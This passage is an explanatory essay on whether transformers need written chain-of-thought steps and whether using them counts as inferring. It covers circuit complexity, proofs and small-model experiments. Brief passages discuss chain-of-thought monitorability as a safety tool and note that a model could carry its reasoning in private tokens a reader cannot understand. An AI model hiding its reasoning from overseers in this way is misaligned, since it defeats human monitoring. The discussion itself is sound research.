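# Written reasoning steps that language models cannot do without, and whether using them is inferring

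## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Many of these models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that PaLM, a large Google model, achieved the best score then known on a set of mathematical word problems with just eight worked examples in its prompt. Developers have since trained models to write the steps without being prompted to.

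Whether a language model that uses written reasoning steps is inferring, in the sense that a person infers, is a question for the philosophy of mind as much as for computer science. On most tasks it is hard to make progress on this question, because the model might have reached its answer without the steps. The best available mathematics suggests that on some problems it could not have. If language models infer anywhere, these problems look like the cases to examine.

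### Five cups

Five cups, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row in that order. Someone reads out a list of shuffles and asks for the order at the end. With three shuffles, and the order written down after each, it goes like this:

- Start: 1 2 3 4 5
- Swap the cups in the first and third places: 3 2 1 4 5
- Move the last cup to the front: 5 3 2 1 4
- Swap the cups in the second and fifth places: 5 4 2 1 3

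The answer is 5 4 2 1 3. Anyone with a pencil can work this out, because each line needs only the line before it and the next shuffle. The order of the shuffles matters. Doing the second before the first leaves the cups at 2 1 5 3 4 instead of 5 3 2 1 4. Guessing hardly ever works, because there are 120 possible orders for the cups. The list can be any length, and the three-thousandth line is no harder to write than the third, as long as the line before it is there to read.

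In mathematical terms, the task is to compose permutations of five items. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it as one of their test problems in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a similar task that allows only half of the 120 rearrangements, and they note that a chain that records the running result after each rearrangement solves it exactly.

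### What happens in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains plainly. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and then revises these lists in stages, called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's numbers with information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and one of them becomes the output. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model then adds that token to the text and runs again on the longer text. The chain of thought consists of the tokens the model writes between the question and the answer. As it produces each new token, it can read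 all the earlier ones.

Inside the stack, information moves up from one layer to the next and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. Suppose a model reading the list of shuffles has worked out, by its top layer, that the cups stand at 5 3 2 1 4 after the second shuffle. The third shuffle has to be applied to that order, but no layer remains above to apply it, and the layers below, which could apply it, have no access to the result. If the model writes 5 3 2 1 4 into the text, the result re-enters at the bottom and every layer can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, illustrate this with a diagram of the layers in which some points are connected only through a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, likewise treat the chain of thought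 as the only route from later layers to earlier ones.

This would not matter much if all work were parallel, meaning that its parts could be done at the same time. A transformer does an enormous amount of parallel work in a single pass, but it lacks serial depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect depth with time, because depth determines how long a computation takes when every operation has its own processor.

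Whether a row of coins shows an odd number of heads does not depend on the order of the coins, and one layer of a transformer can gather information from the whole row. The tally therefore takes few stages, however long the row is. Li and colleagues use problems of this type, which can be solved in parallel, as a contrast to the shuffles, and they found that a single layer was enough for the odd-or-even case.

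Tracking the cups is harder to divide among helpers, but it doesn't have to be done one shuffle at a time. One helper could combine the first two shuffles into a single rearrangement without knowing where the cups are, while another combines the third and fourth, and so on. If the helpers keep combining the results in pairs, a thousand shuffles take ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and nobody knows how to keep the number constant without an absurd number of helpers. A transformer has a constant number of layers. A longer prompt doesn't help, because according to He and colleagues' analysis, extra input makes the computation wider but never deeper. Written steps do help, because according to Li and colleagues, the network's depth limits how many serial computations a model can do without a chain, and T written steps raise that limit to T.

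### Necessary for whom?

The claim is about a single model, whose layers are fixed, and lists of shuffles that keep getting longer. It doesn't imply that a model needs a chain for three shuffles, which a large model may well manage in a single pass. For any fixed length, some sufficiently large network could get every list right, if only by storing a table of answers.

Saying that a model needs its steps can mean two things. Steps are *necessary in principle* when no model of that kind could succeed without them. They are *necessary in practice* when the models that researchers have tested fail without them, though some model of that kind could succeed. The argument about long lists of shuffles is for necessity in principle. In the usual mathematical setting, it depends on the unproved conjecture that the problem lies outside TC0, a class of problems solvable at fixed depth that serves as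 a standard upper limit on one forward pass. For competition mathematics, the evidence supports only necessity in practice. In tests by He and colleagues, open models lost more than half of their accuracy on such problems without the content of their chains, but nobody knows how well the best possible fixed-depth computation would do on them.

Models also often write steps that they don't need in either sense, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud. A written chain of thought is therefore not by itself a sign that the problem required one.

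### The argument in numbered form

1. Some problems need serial depth that grows with the size of the input.
2. One forward pass of a transformer has a fixed serial depth.
3. So a transformer that solves long instances of these problems uses the content of its written steps.
4. To draw an answer from the content of earlier steps is to infer.

Therefore, a transformer that solves long instances of these problems infers.

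The first two premises belong to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Proofs are relevant to both, but the weak point of premise 1 is the conjecture just mentioned. Premise 2 is a claim about one design, and it is false for other models researchers have built that feed their internal states back into the stack without writing anything readable.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, given that the chain is the only way to get more depth. But a theorem about every transformer doesn't establish how trained ones behave at the lengths people use, so experiments also matter. Some experiments train small transformers on problems like the one with the cups, with and without written steps. Others have large models answer arithmetic or multi-step factual questions without writing steps, or delete or scramble the steps before the model answers.

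Premise 4 is a philosophical claim, and accounts of inference differ on it. On some accounts, a thinker infers only if they appreciate how the premises support the conclusion, while on others the right kind of rule-governed transition is enough.

No philosopher appears to have defended the whole of this argument in print, and it is best read as a reconstruction from parts that do have defenders. Korbak and colleagues come closest. They hold that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, which amounts to the first three premises. Their purpose is safety, since people can read a model's plans if it has to write them down. They use the words "reasoning" and "cognition" freely but do not say what would make a step an inference, so premise 4 is missing.

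Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, accepts the conclusion on other grounds. He described to GPT-4 a roll of toilet paper on an uneven table and asked what would happen to the roll. He thinks that once it is clear that models aren't copying such answers from their training text, the claim that they infer needs little further argument. This argument rests on the models' performance and doesn't depend on their needing written steps, so it would apply equally well to a model that answered at once.

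### Steps that cannot be for show

The cup problem answers the common objection that models don't reason because their stated steps may be for show. The usual term for such steps is *post-hoc reasoning*, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies to cases where the model's answer is settled before the chain begins. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between a chain that works as computation and one that works as rationalisation.

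There is evidence for this doubt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a model's answer often stays the same when experimenters cut its chain short or insert errors. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Researchers interviewed for the essay granted that findings about smaller open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Millière and Buckner raise the doubt philosophically, arguing that when a person works through a proof on paper, the output of one step is a key part of the input to the next, but that this need not be true of a model's chain.

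If the conjecture is right, a model that keeps getting long lists of shuffles right must reach the answer through the steps it writes, rather than computing it first and adding the steps afterwards. Suppose the model had computed the final order of the cups before it wrote its first step. The order would then have been available after one forward pass, and a second pass could have printed it. Two passes would have solved a problem that, under the conjecture, no constant number of passes can solve for lists of every length.

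This is a real gain, but it applies only to the chain as a whole, and many sentences inside the chain could still be idle. It also concerns only the information that the tokens carry, which need not match what they mean to a reader. For example, a model could learn 120 bird names, one for each order of the cups, and write "heron, wren, heron, owl" before giving the right answer. Every name would be load-bearing, because the model would need that exact word to go on, yet a reader would find no step about cups. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use tokens in this private way, but think that current models mostly don't, because their early training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. They say explicitly that none of their theorems requires the chain to be readable.

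"Content" therefore has to mean more in premise 4 than in premise 3. In premise 3 it can mean whatever information the tokens hold. If it means only that in premise 4, then a ten-line program that stores the order of the cups and updates it after each shuffle is also inferring, which few people would accept. If it means something richer, such as what the step states and the model accepts, then the mathematics has not yet shown that the model uses such content.

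### Inferring as something a thinker does

Engineers use "inference" for any run of a trained model. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, introduces the different, philosophical sense with an example. He wakes one morning and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. He concludes that they are, and this affects his choice of shoes.

Boghossian places the episode between two kinds of process that psychologists distinguish. It is quick and takes little attention, like the automatic processing that lets someone see that one object is farther away than another. But it is also conscious and voluntary, like checking a long argument. Most importantly, it is person-level, meaning that the thinker does it, rather than a part of the thinker. Boghossian wants to explain inference in this sense, and he also requires that the thinker take the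 premises to support the conclusion.

We can compare it with a line of the cup problem: the order is 3 2 1 4 5; the last cup moves to the front; so the order is 5 3 2 1 4. This line has two premises and a conclusion, which then serves as a premise for the next line. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers chains of thought at least analogous to a person's thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. *Why think step by step?* starts from the same comparison, noting that people who work through a series of mental steps can make inferences they could not have made directly, even though they get no new information from the world.

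The likeness doesn't settle whether the model infers, because a capacity can depend on inference without its owner inferring anything. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) make this point in *How LLMs Might Think*, which argues that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate one thought with another. In their example, the visual system has to infer the layout of a scene from ambiguous signals, but no one supposes that the person who sees is making those inferences.

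Early visual processing is necessary for seeing a cup, but that does not make it something the perceiver does. A defender of the argument can reply that written steps are unlike early vision because the whole model produces them and then reads them. That may well be a relevant difference, but it depends on where the steps are, not on whether they are necessary.

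## Proofs of what written steps let a transformer compute

The argument's first two premises compare the depth a problem needs with the depth one forward pass supplies. Complexity theorists measure both with Boolean circuits, and most of the proofs convert a transformer into a circuit or a circuit into a transformer.

### Circuits and four classes of problem

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of zeros and ones into an answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its one input. Wires run only forwards, from the inputs to the output. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates a signal goes through on the longest route to the output.

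For example, a circuit with two inputs, A and B, might have a NOT gate that reads A and an AND gate that reads B and the NOT gate's output. The circuit outputs 1 only when A is 0 and B is 1. Its depth is 2 because the AND gate has to wait for the NOT gate.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists compare these families by how their size and depth grow with n. They usually require polynomial size, which means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Without this restriction, depth would hardly matter, because a shallow circuit could contain a table of answers for all 2ⁿ possible inputs.

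Four classes of problem come up in the proofs. All of them assume polynomial size.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | fixed | Are all n coins heads? |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | fixed | Are more than half of the n coins heads? |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | grows as log n | Do these n shuffles return five cups to their starting order? |
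| P | any of these | no separate limit | What does this circuit output on these inputs? |

P is better known as the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Each class contains the ones above it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that AC0 is known to be strictly smaller than TC0 because AC0 circuits cannot compute a majority. Very little else has been proved, not even that TC0 is smaller than P.

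Deciding whether a row of coins shows an odd number of heads is also in TC0 but not in AC0. Majority gates can test whether at least k coins are heads, or at most k. For every odd k up to n, a circuit can join both tests with an AND gate to check whether exactly k coins are heads. One OR gate then combines the results, so the circuit's depth is fixed.

### What one pass can do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Their main assumption is that the model's precision, the number of binary digits it uses to store each number, grows in proportion to log n. That is enough for one position in the text to store the address of another, but not the whole input. Earlier authors had shown that transformers with unlimited precision can compute anything a computer can, but no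 real machine has unlimited precision.

The proof replaces the transformer with circuits piece by piece. For an input of n tokens, the numbers at one position take up at most c log₂ n bits, for some constant c, so together they can take at most n^c different values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of them with a lookup table, using one AND gate for each row, with NOT gates before the AND gates and OR gates after them. This circuit has depth 3 and size polynomial in n. For an input of 1,000 tokens and c = 2, there are about 20 bits and a million rows.

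A layer then goes as follows:

- Attention scores how relevant each position is to each other position. Tables do this for all pairs at once, at depth 3.
- For each position, the layer adds up the n scores, so that it can turn them into proportions. Majority gates make it possible to add n numbers at some fixed depth, which we can call s.
- The layer multiplies each position's numbers by the matching proportion, using tables at depth 3, and adds up the results at depth s.
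- A last table, again at depth 3, updates the numbers at each position.

Each layer adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth, and turning tokens into numbers at the start adds 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. This depth doesn't depend on the input length n, as premise 2 requires.

Real models store each number in 16 or 32 bits, however long the input is. Li and colleagues proved that with constant precision, a single pass is limited to AC0, because of rounding. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and adds up a long row of ones. It gets to 100 and stays there, because 101 rounds back to 100. On long enough inputs, a model that rounds like this can't count the ones, so it can't tell whether their number is odd or even.

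They also found a gap in the TC0 proof, which treats a long sum as if the machine rounded once, at the end, when computers round after every addition. Li and colleagues repaired this for numbers with a fixed decimal point and left the floating-point case open. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the TC0 limit for logarithmic precision without restricting it to fixed-point numbers, but they refer readers to the original papers for the exact assumptions.

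The cup problem is provably outside AC0, so a constant-precision transformer needs written steps to track the cups through long lists. This result doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it also doesn't show that the steps are needed for serial depth. The same proof applies to the odd-or-even coins, a problem that is about as parallel as a problem can be, and the model fails there because it can't count. Logarithmic precision removes that limitation, which makes it a fairer test of a claim about serial depth, but the proof then requires the conjecture.

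### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can compute whatever a circuit of size T can. The small circuit above illustrates the construction. Its parts are numbered in order, with input A as 1, input B as 2, the NOT gate as 3 and the AND gate as 4. The prompt gives A = 0 and B = 1, and the chain lists each gate's value in turn.

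The model also needs the wiring diagram. Li and colleagues put it in the position encodings, which are numbers that a transformer adds to each token to mark its place in the text. At place 2, the encoding specifies that the next gate is a NOT gate reading place 1. At place 3, it specifies an AND gate reading places 2 and 3. The model then runs twice:

- From place 2, attention fetches the 0 at place 1. The rest of the layer flips it, and the model writes 1 at place 3.
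- From place 3, attention fetches the 1 at place 2 and the 1 at place 3. The model applies AND and writes 1, which is the answer.

Every pass fetches two values and applies one gate. This works even if the circuit is thousands of gates deep, because each value the model writes becomes input to the first layer on later passes, so the number of written steps needed depends only on the number of gates.

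The second pass resembles a simple logical argument: B is true, "not A" is true, so both are true. But the written chain is just "1 1". The position encodings connect it to A and B, and someone who saw only the text couldn't recover that connection. The computation therefore depends on written steps that don't express any claim a reader could understand.

The theorem also has a technical weakness. The wiring depends on n, so the theorem supplies a different model for each input length. Such families can be unrealistically powerful, because each member can have the answer to some unsolvable problem built in. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses a single set of weights for all lengths. Its transformer imitates a Turing machine instead of a circuit, writing one token for each step of the machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical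 model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time.

The transformer has only a record of past moves, not a tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta's solution has three parts. The model adds up the past moves to work out where the head is now, finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was in the same place, and reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

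Finding the right step is tricky because attention produces averages. If the head is at place 3 on step 10 and again on step 25, attention yields 3/10 the first time and 3/25 the second, which don't match. But it can also yield 1/10 and 1/25. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/25, 1/25) are both in the ratio 3 to 1, so they become identical when rescaled to the same length. Merrill and Sabharwal find exact matches this way, using a version of layer normalisation, a rescaling operation that transformers already contain.

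### How much each extra step adds

How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input.

The chain adds little if the number of steps grows only as log n, as Li and colleagues explain. With two possible tokens at each step, a chain of ten steps can go 1,024 ways. A circuit can check all 1,024 in parallel and keep the answer from the one that matches what the model would write. In general, logarithmically many steps allow only polynomially many chains, so the circuit stays at fixed depth and polynomial size. A thousand steps would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, too many to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper left open the possibility that logarithmic chains reach somewhat beyond TC0. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), they credit Li and colleagues with tightening the limit to TC0.

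A transformer can recognise every regular language if it writes a number of steps proportional to n. Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once from left to right. The cup problem is one of them, and its states are the 120 orders of the cups. For any regular language, the chain can record the machine's state after each symbol, as it does for the cups.

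With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They can solve every problem in P because they can imitate Turing machines, and they can solve no others because an ordinary computer can run a transformer polynomially many times in polynomial time. The result assumes a slightly idealised transformer in which attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, a position can't attend to itself, and each part of a layer can select some of its input before normalising it. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably not feasible in practice.

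In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable function r of n that is at least n, and any positive number e, transformers that write a number of steps proportional to r^(1+e) can solve all the problems they can solve with a number proportional to r, and more. For example, they can solve some problems with a number of steps proportional to n^1.01 but not with a number proportional to n.

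The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which says that computers with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. A Turing machine can imitate a transformer's r written steps in at most r³ steps of its own. Some problems take more than r³ machine steps but no more than r⁹, and a transformer can solve those with r⁹ written steps. So r⁹ written steps solve strictly more problems than r. To narrow the gap, suppose that r^1.01 steps solved nothing that r steps couldn't. Take a problem solvable with r^1.02 steps and pad its inputs with meaningless asterisks. Measured against the longer input, the same chain counts as only r^1.01 steps, so by assumption a shorter chain would solve the padded problem. A model given the original input can write the asterisks itself and then continue with the shorter chain, so r^1.02 steps would also solve nothing that r steps couldn't. Each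 repetition of this argument doubles the exponent's excess over 1. After ten rounds the exponent has passed 9, which contradicts the earlier result that r⁹ steps solve more problems than r.

This proof does not rely on any conjecture. A model that may use n steps can also use none, so the proof implies that, in this idealised setting, some problems can be solved with a chain but not in any single pass. Written steps are therefore necessary in principle for those problems.

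But the argument needs a problem that requires serial depth, and these might only require a lot of work. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so one pass costs about n² operations. A problem that takes n³ operations won't fit into one pass even if all of them could happen at once. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use the same accounting to derive a minimum chain length: if every algorithm for a problem takes t operations, a chain for it needs at least about t/n² steps. They point out that this is rarely useful, since hardly any specific problem has a proven minimum operation count high enough to give a useful minimum chain length. The method can't establish anything about the cups, which take only about n operations.

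### Why the cups are hard

Mathematicians call the collection of all 120 rearrangements of five items S5. The *word problem* of S5 is to decide whether n of these rearrangements, done in order, return every item to its starting position. Tracking each item's position through the sequence is enough to solve it.

Li and colleagues rely on David Barrington's 1986 theorem that the word problem of S5 is NC1-complete. AC0 circuits can therefore translate any instance of an NC1 problem into a list of shuffles of five cups that returns the cups to their starting order exactly when the answer is yes.

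Suppose someone shuffles three cups using two swaps, each controlled by its own bit and performed only if that bit is 1. The first swap exchanges the cups in the first and second places, and the second exchanges those in the second and third. The person does the first swap, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either bit is 0, any swap made is undone and the cups return to their original order. If both are 1, the order goes from 1 2 3 to 2 1 3, then 2 3 1, then 3 2 1 and finally 3 1 2. The cups end up out of order only when both bits are 1, so the four moves work as an AND gate.

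To build a whole circuit, one nests such sequences inside one another. With four cups or fewer, the effect eventually cancels out as the nesting gets deeper, but with five the sequences can be chosen so that it survives at any depth. Each level of nesting makes the list of shuffles four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² shuffles, which is still polynomial.

If fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could solve the word problem of S5, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The conjecture is that they differ. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track the cups through lists of every length in one pass, while a chain of n steps is enough.

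### Grouping the shuffles

The cup problem is hard, but helpers can still combine the shuffles in pairs, as an example with four shuffles shows. Write each shuffle as a list of which old place fills each new one. Swapping the first and third cups is (3 2 1 4 5), and moving the last cup to the front is (5 1 2 3 4). Done in that order, they combine into (5 3 2 1 4). If the next two shuffles swap the second and fifth cups and then the first and fourth, they combine into (4 5 3 1 2). Combining the two results in order gives (1 4 2 5 3), the same arrangement as following the cups through all four shuffles.

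Each combination is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 entries, which takes a fixed depth. The total depth therefore grows as log₂ n, and a million shuffles take twenty rounds. The conjecture concerns only the difference between this slow growth and no growth.

Merrill and Sabharwal turned this into a result about transformers whose depth can grow with the input length n. They proved that a transformer can recognize any regular language by repeating one block of eight layers about log₂ n times and adding nine more layers at the end, with the same weights for every input length. If the layers can differ, 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore handle lists up to some length, and four more layers double that length. When they trained transformers on a version of the cup problem with lists of up to 1,024 shuffles, doubling the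 length the models could handle took 4.8 extra layers. Doubling the models' width added only about seven shuffles to that length.

They proved a similar result for the task of finding whether a network of points and links contains a route from one point to another. Once the model has computed which pairs are connected by a route of at most eight links, it can find those connected by at most sixteen by looking for a point in the middle. About log₂ n rounds are again enough.

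So log n extra layers can take a transformer beyond TC0 (if the conjecture holds), whereas log n written steps can't. A layer passes on numbers at all n positions at once, while a written step passes on only one token. Grouping the shuffles requires passing n/2 results from the first round to the second, and a chain of twenty tokens can't hold them. A model that writes its steps therefore follows the cups one shuffle at a time, even though the problem has a much shallower solution, so the length of its chain is a poor guide to how serial the problem is.

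The circuit value problem is a better example of serial work. Given a description of a circuit and values for its inputs, the task is to find its output. The problem is P-complete, which means that every problem in P translates into it. Grouping worked for the cups because any stretch of the list, however long, has one of only 120 possible effects. The middle section of a circuit has no such short summary. If 100 wires run into it, a full description of its effect could take a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Unless every problem in P turns out to be solvable at a depth of some power of log n, Merrill and Sabharwal's growing transformers can't solve this problem either. With a chain, a model can work through the gates in order.

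The circuit value result also needs a weaker assumption than the cups result. A single pass cannot solve the cups problem if TC0 differs from NC1, and it cannot solve the circuit value problem if TC0 differs from P. Because P contains NC1, TC0 could differ from P even if it equaled NC1, so the circuit value problem is the safer support for premise 1.

### How short a chain can be

The results so far give chain lengths that are sufficient. Other proofs give lengths below which no chain can work. These proofs don't rely on conjectures because they make stronger assumptions about attention.

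Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume that each attention unit looks at exactly one position, the one that matches best. They prove that such a transformer needs a chain of length proportional to n to tell whether the number of heads among n coins is odd. A single unit is enough to tell whether all the coins are heads, because it can look straight at a tail if there is one. Every coin matters to both questions, so the need for a long chain doesn't follow simply from each unit looking at only one coin.

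Their proof fixes some of the coins in advance, so that each attention unit's best match is always among the fixed ones. Most of the coins stay free, but each internal number in the model now depends on only a few of them. Fixing a few more coins for each written token then determines the whole chain. If the chain grows more slowly than n, some coins are still free once the model's answer is determined. Turning over one of those coins changes the right answer but not the model's.

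The same method shows that regular languages in AC0 need no chain, while all other regular languages need one that grows at least in proportion to n. The cup problem is outside AC0, so for transformers of this kind, no notation could compress a long list of shuffles into a much shorter chain.

Tomlinson and colleagues limit the flow of information instead. In their model, called a bounded attention prefix oracle or BAPO, one can cut the text at any point. What comes before the cut can affect the next token only through a summary of a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of tokens picked out by attention. The computation on either side of the cut can be as powerful as one likes. They proved that three problems still need chains at least proportional to the size of the input:

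- deciding whether more than half of a row of bits are 1;
- deciding whether two numbers in a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of some given number;
- deciding whether there is a route between two points in a network, where the chain grows with the number of links.

For the majority problem, the proof starts from the fact that a fixed number of bits allows only a fixed number of summaries, so with enough different beginnings, two must share a summary. Tomlinson and colleagues add decoy tokens that absorb the attention at every step, so the model writes the same chain in both cases. They then choose an ending for which the right answers differ. They also tested commercial models on all three problems. GPT-5.2 used a number of reasoning tokens roughly proportional to the input, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Performance fell sharply when the token budget was too small.

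These results differ on which coin problems need written steps. With logarithmic precision, a single pass can in principle determine both whether most of the coins are heads and whether the number of heads is odd. If each attention unit attends to only one position, determining whether the number is odd takes a long chain. In the BAPO model, that problem takes no chain, because one bit is enough to record whether the number so far is odd, but determining the majority takes a long chain, because it requires a running count. Neither problem is serial in the sense of premise 1. A transformer can thus depend on its written steps because it lacks depth, can't count, or can't move enough information at once.

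Tomlinson and colleagues give one example in which the length of the chain grows with the number of dependent steps. Each entry in a list gives the location of another entry, and the task is to start at one entry and follow these locations for some number of jumps. The problem is too hard for a single step of their model, but the chain it needs grows with the number of jumps rather than the length of the list.

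### What the proofs leave open

This work usually assumes the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, but no one is close to proving it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that transformers could be used to test conjectures of this kind. If a transformer trained on a problem thought to lie outside TC0 did perfectly on harder cases than it had seen in training, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0.

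The theorems also require the right answer every time, so a model could answer correctly in a single pass for most lists of a given length even if it can't for all of them. And they concern lists of unlimited length, while the length that a fixed stack of layers can handle grows exponentially with the number of layers. This leaves a serious gap between the theorems and the models people use.

The limits on a single pass hold for all possible weights, so training cannot remove them. The constructions with written steps show only that suitable weights exist, so a model could have enough steps available and never learn to use them.

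Written steps can also be necessary in practice when they aren't in principle. In principle a transformer can tell odd from even without a chain, but Amiri and colleagues report that trained transformers consistently struggle to learn this on long inputs unless they get one. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that every coin affects the answer. Weights that respond to all the coins at once are hard to reach through training, because slight changes to them ruin the result. We can't tell from theory alone what a trained model needs, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem, with and without written steps.

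## Small transformers trained with and without written steps

The proofs establish what a transformer could do with the right weights. To find out what training produces, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights on synthetic problems. It is hard to rule out that a commercial language model's training text included a test question or its answer, but a program can generate an endless supply of new synthetic problems. Each model was trained on at most 64 million examples. There are about 25 billion lists of five shuffles and 6 × 10²⁰ lists of ten, so memorizing answers would barely help. Every batch was new, so accuracy during training was also accuracy on unseen problems.

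Li and colleagues trained their own models, so they could also choose the number of layers. They varied this depth, which is the quantity that matters in the theory, and kept the width fixed. They trained a separate model for each problem and each input length.

### Three ways to train on one problem

Take the problem of adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7, which mathematicians call addition modulo 7. For the input 3 5 6 2, the running remainders are 3, 1, 0 and 2, so the answer is 2. Li and colleagues trained models on such problems in three ways:

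- **Answer only.** The model reads 3 5 6 2 and learns to produce 2.
- **Hints.** The model learns to produce 3, 1, 0 and 2 at the four input positions as it reads. At the third position, for example, it has read 3 5 6 and should produce 0. Its outputs do not go back into the text.
- **Chain of thought.** The model reads the whole input and then learns to write 3 1 0 2, with each token it writes available for the next.

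A model trained on chains gets four correct results per problem instead of one, so it might do better simply because it has more information about the task. The hint condition controls for this by giving a model the same four results without letting it read its own results back. He and colleagues later gave their own no-chain models this kind of help, which they consider the strongest supervision possible without an explicit chain.

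The scoring was stricter for the chain models. The other models only had to get the final answer right, while a chain model had to predict every token of the correct chain.

### Four problems

Besides modular addition and the composition of five-item shuffles, Li and colleagues used iterated squaring and the circuit value problem.

Iterated squaring means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a given prime, and repeating. Starting from 5 with the prime 23, the results are 2, 4, 16, 3 and 9. Cryptographers conjecture that for suitable numbers, the squarings have to be done one after another, and even many parallel processors offer no real shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers, all below 1,000, don't meet the conditions of that conjecture. With fewer than 1,000 possible remainders, the results must start to repeat within 1,000 squarings, so a model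 could count the squarings and look up the answer in a fixed table, however long the input. If models fail at this task without written steps, that is evidence that they need the steps in practice, but not that they need them in principle.

In the circuit value problem, the input describes each gate of a random circuit in four tokens. The chain also uses four tokens per gate: the gate's type, the values of its two inputs and its own value. This is more than the theorem's construction needs, but it lets a reader check the chain line by line.

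On the three problems other than addition, models with a chain always did better than models with hints, which did better than models trained on answers alone. The chain helped most when the model had few layers. Models with a chain could solve these problems once their depth passed a small threshold, while models without one needed a great many layers or failed. On the shuffles, accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20%, which is what a model would get by guessing each cup's number from 1 to 5.

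Modular addition is the contrast case. Its chain also records a running result and supplies the same kind of extra information during training, but the problem is easy to parallelize because attention can add up the whole input at once. With hints, shallow models did well on inputs of moderate length. (This doesn't conflict with the theorem that constant-precision transformers can't count, because the inputs were short enough for 16-bit numbers to keep count.) On the shuffles, hints made little difference. This difference between the two tasks is the best evidence in the experiment that the chain supplied depth and not just information.

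The chain still improved modular addition a lot on long inputs, so a large gain from written steps doesn't show that a problem is serial. The two problems also differ in more than their serial structure. Addition modulo 7 has seven possible running results and one token per number, while the shuffles have 120 possible running results and seven tokens per shuffle. Addition modulo 120 would have been a closer match.

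A deeper transformer might score above 20% in one pass, since Merrill and Sabharwal's models handled longer lists when they had more layers. Li and colleagues found the pattern that the theory predicts for shallow models. But their networks handled only numbers, brackets and a few other symbols, and were trained to reproduce chains the experimenters had designed. A large model trained on human text has many more ways of reaching an answer and may produce text for other reasons, so it may not use its steps in the same way.

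### From short lists to long ones

Because Li and colleagues trained a new model for each length, their results don't show whether a model that learns the steps on short lists can apply them to longer ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They trained one-layer transformers on lists of five instructions, with the correct steps supplied, and then tested them on lists of up to 160.

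They used two tasks. In one, the model follows a single marked cup through shuffles of five cups. In the other, it follows a pointer around a dial with six positions, and each instruction turns the pointer by some amount. The instructions have labels that link them together. For example:

- b is where the cup at a goes when the first and third cups swap.
- c is where the cup at b goes when the last cup moves to the front.

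If a is 3, the chain reads "a = 3, b = 1, c = 2". To write the last step, the model has to find the instruction that starts from b, look up the value of b, and apply the instruction to that value. Attention finds the instruction and the value, and the rest of the layer applies one to the other.

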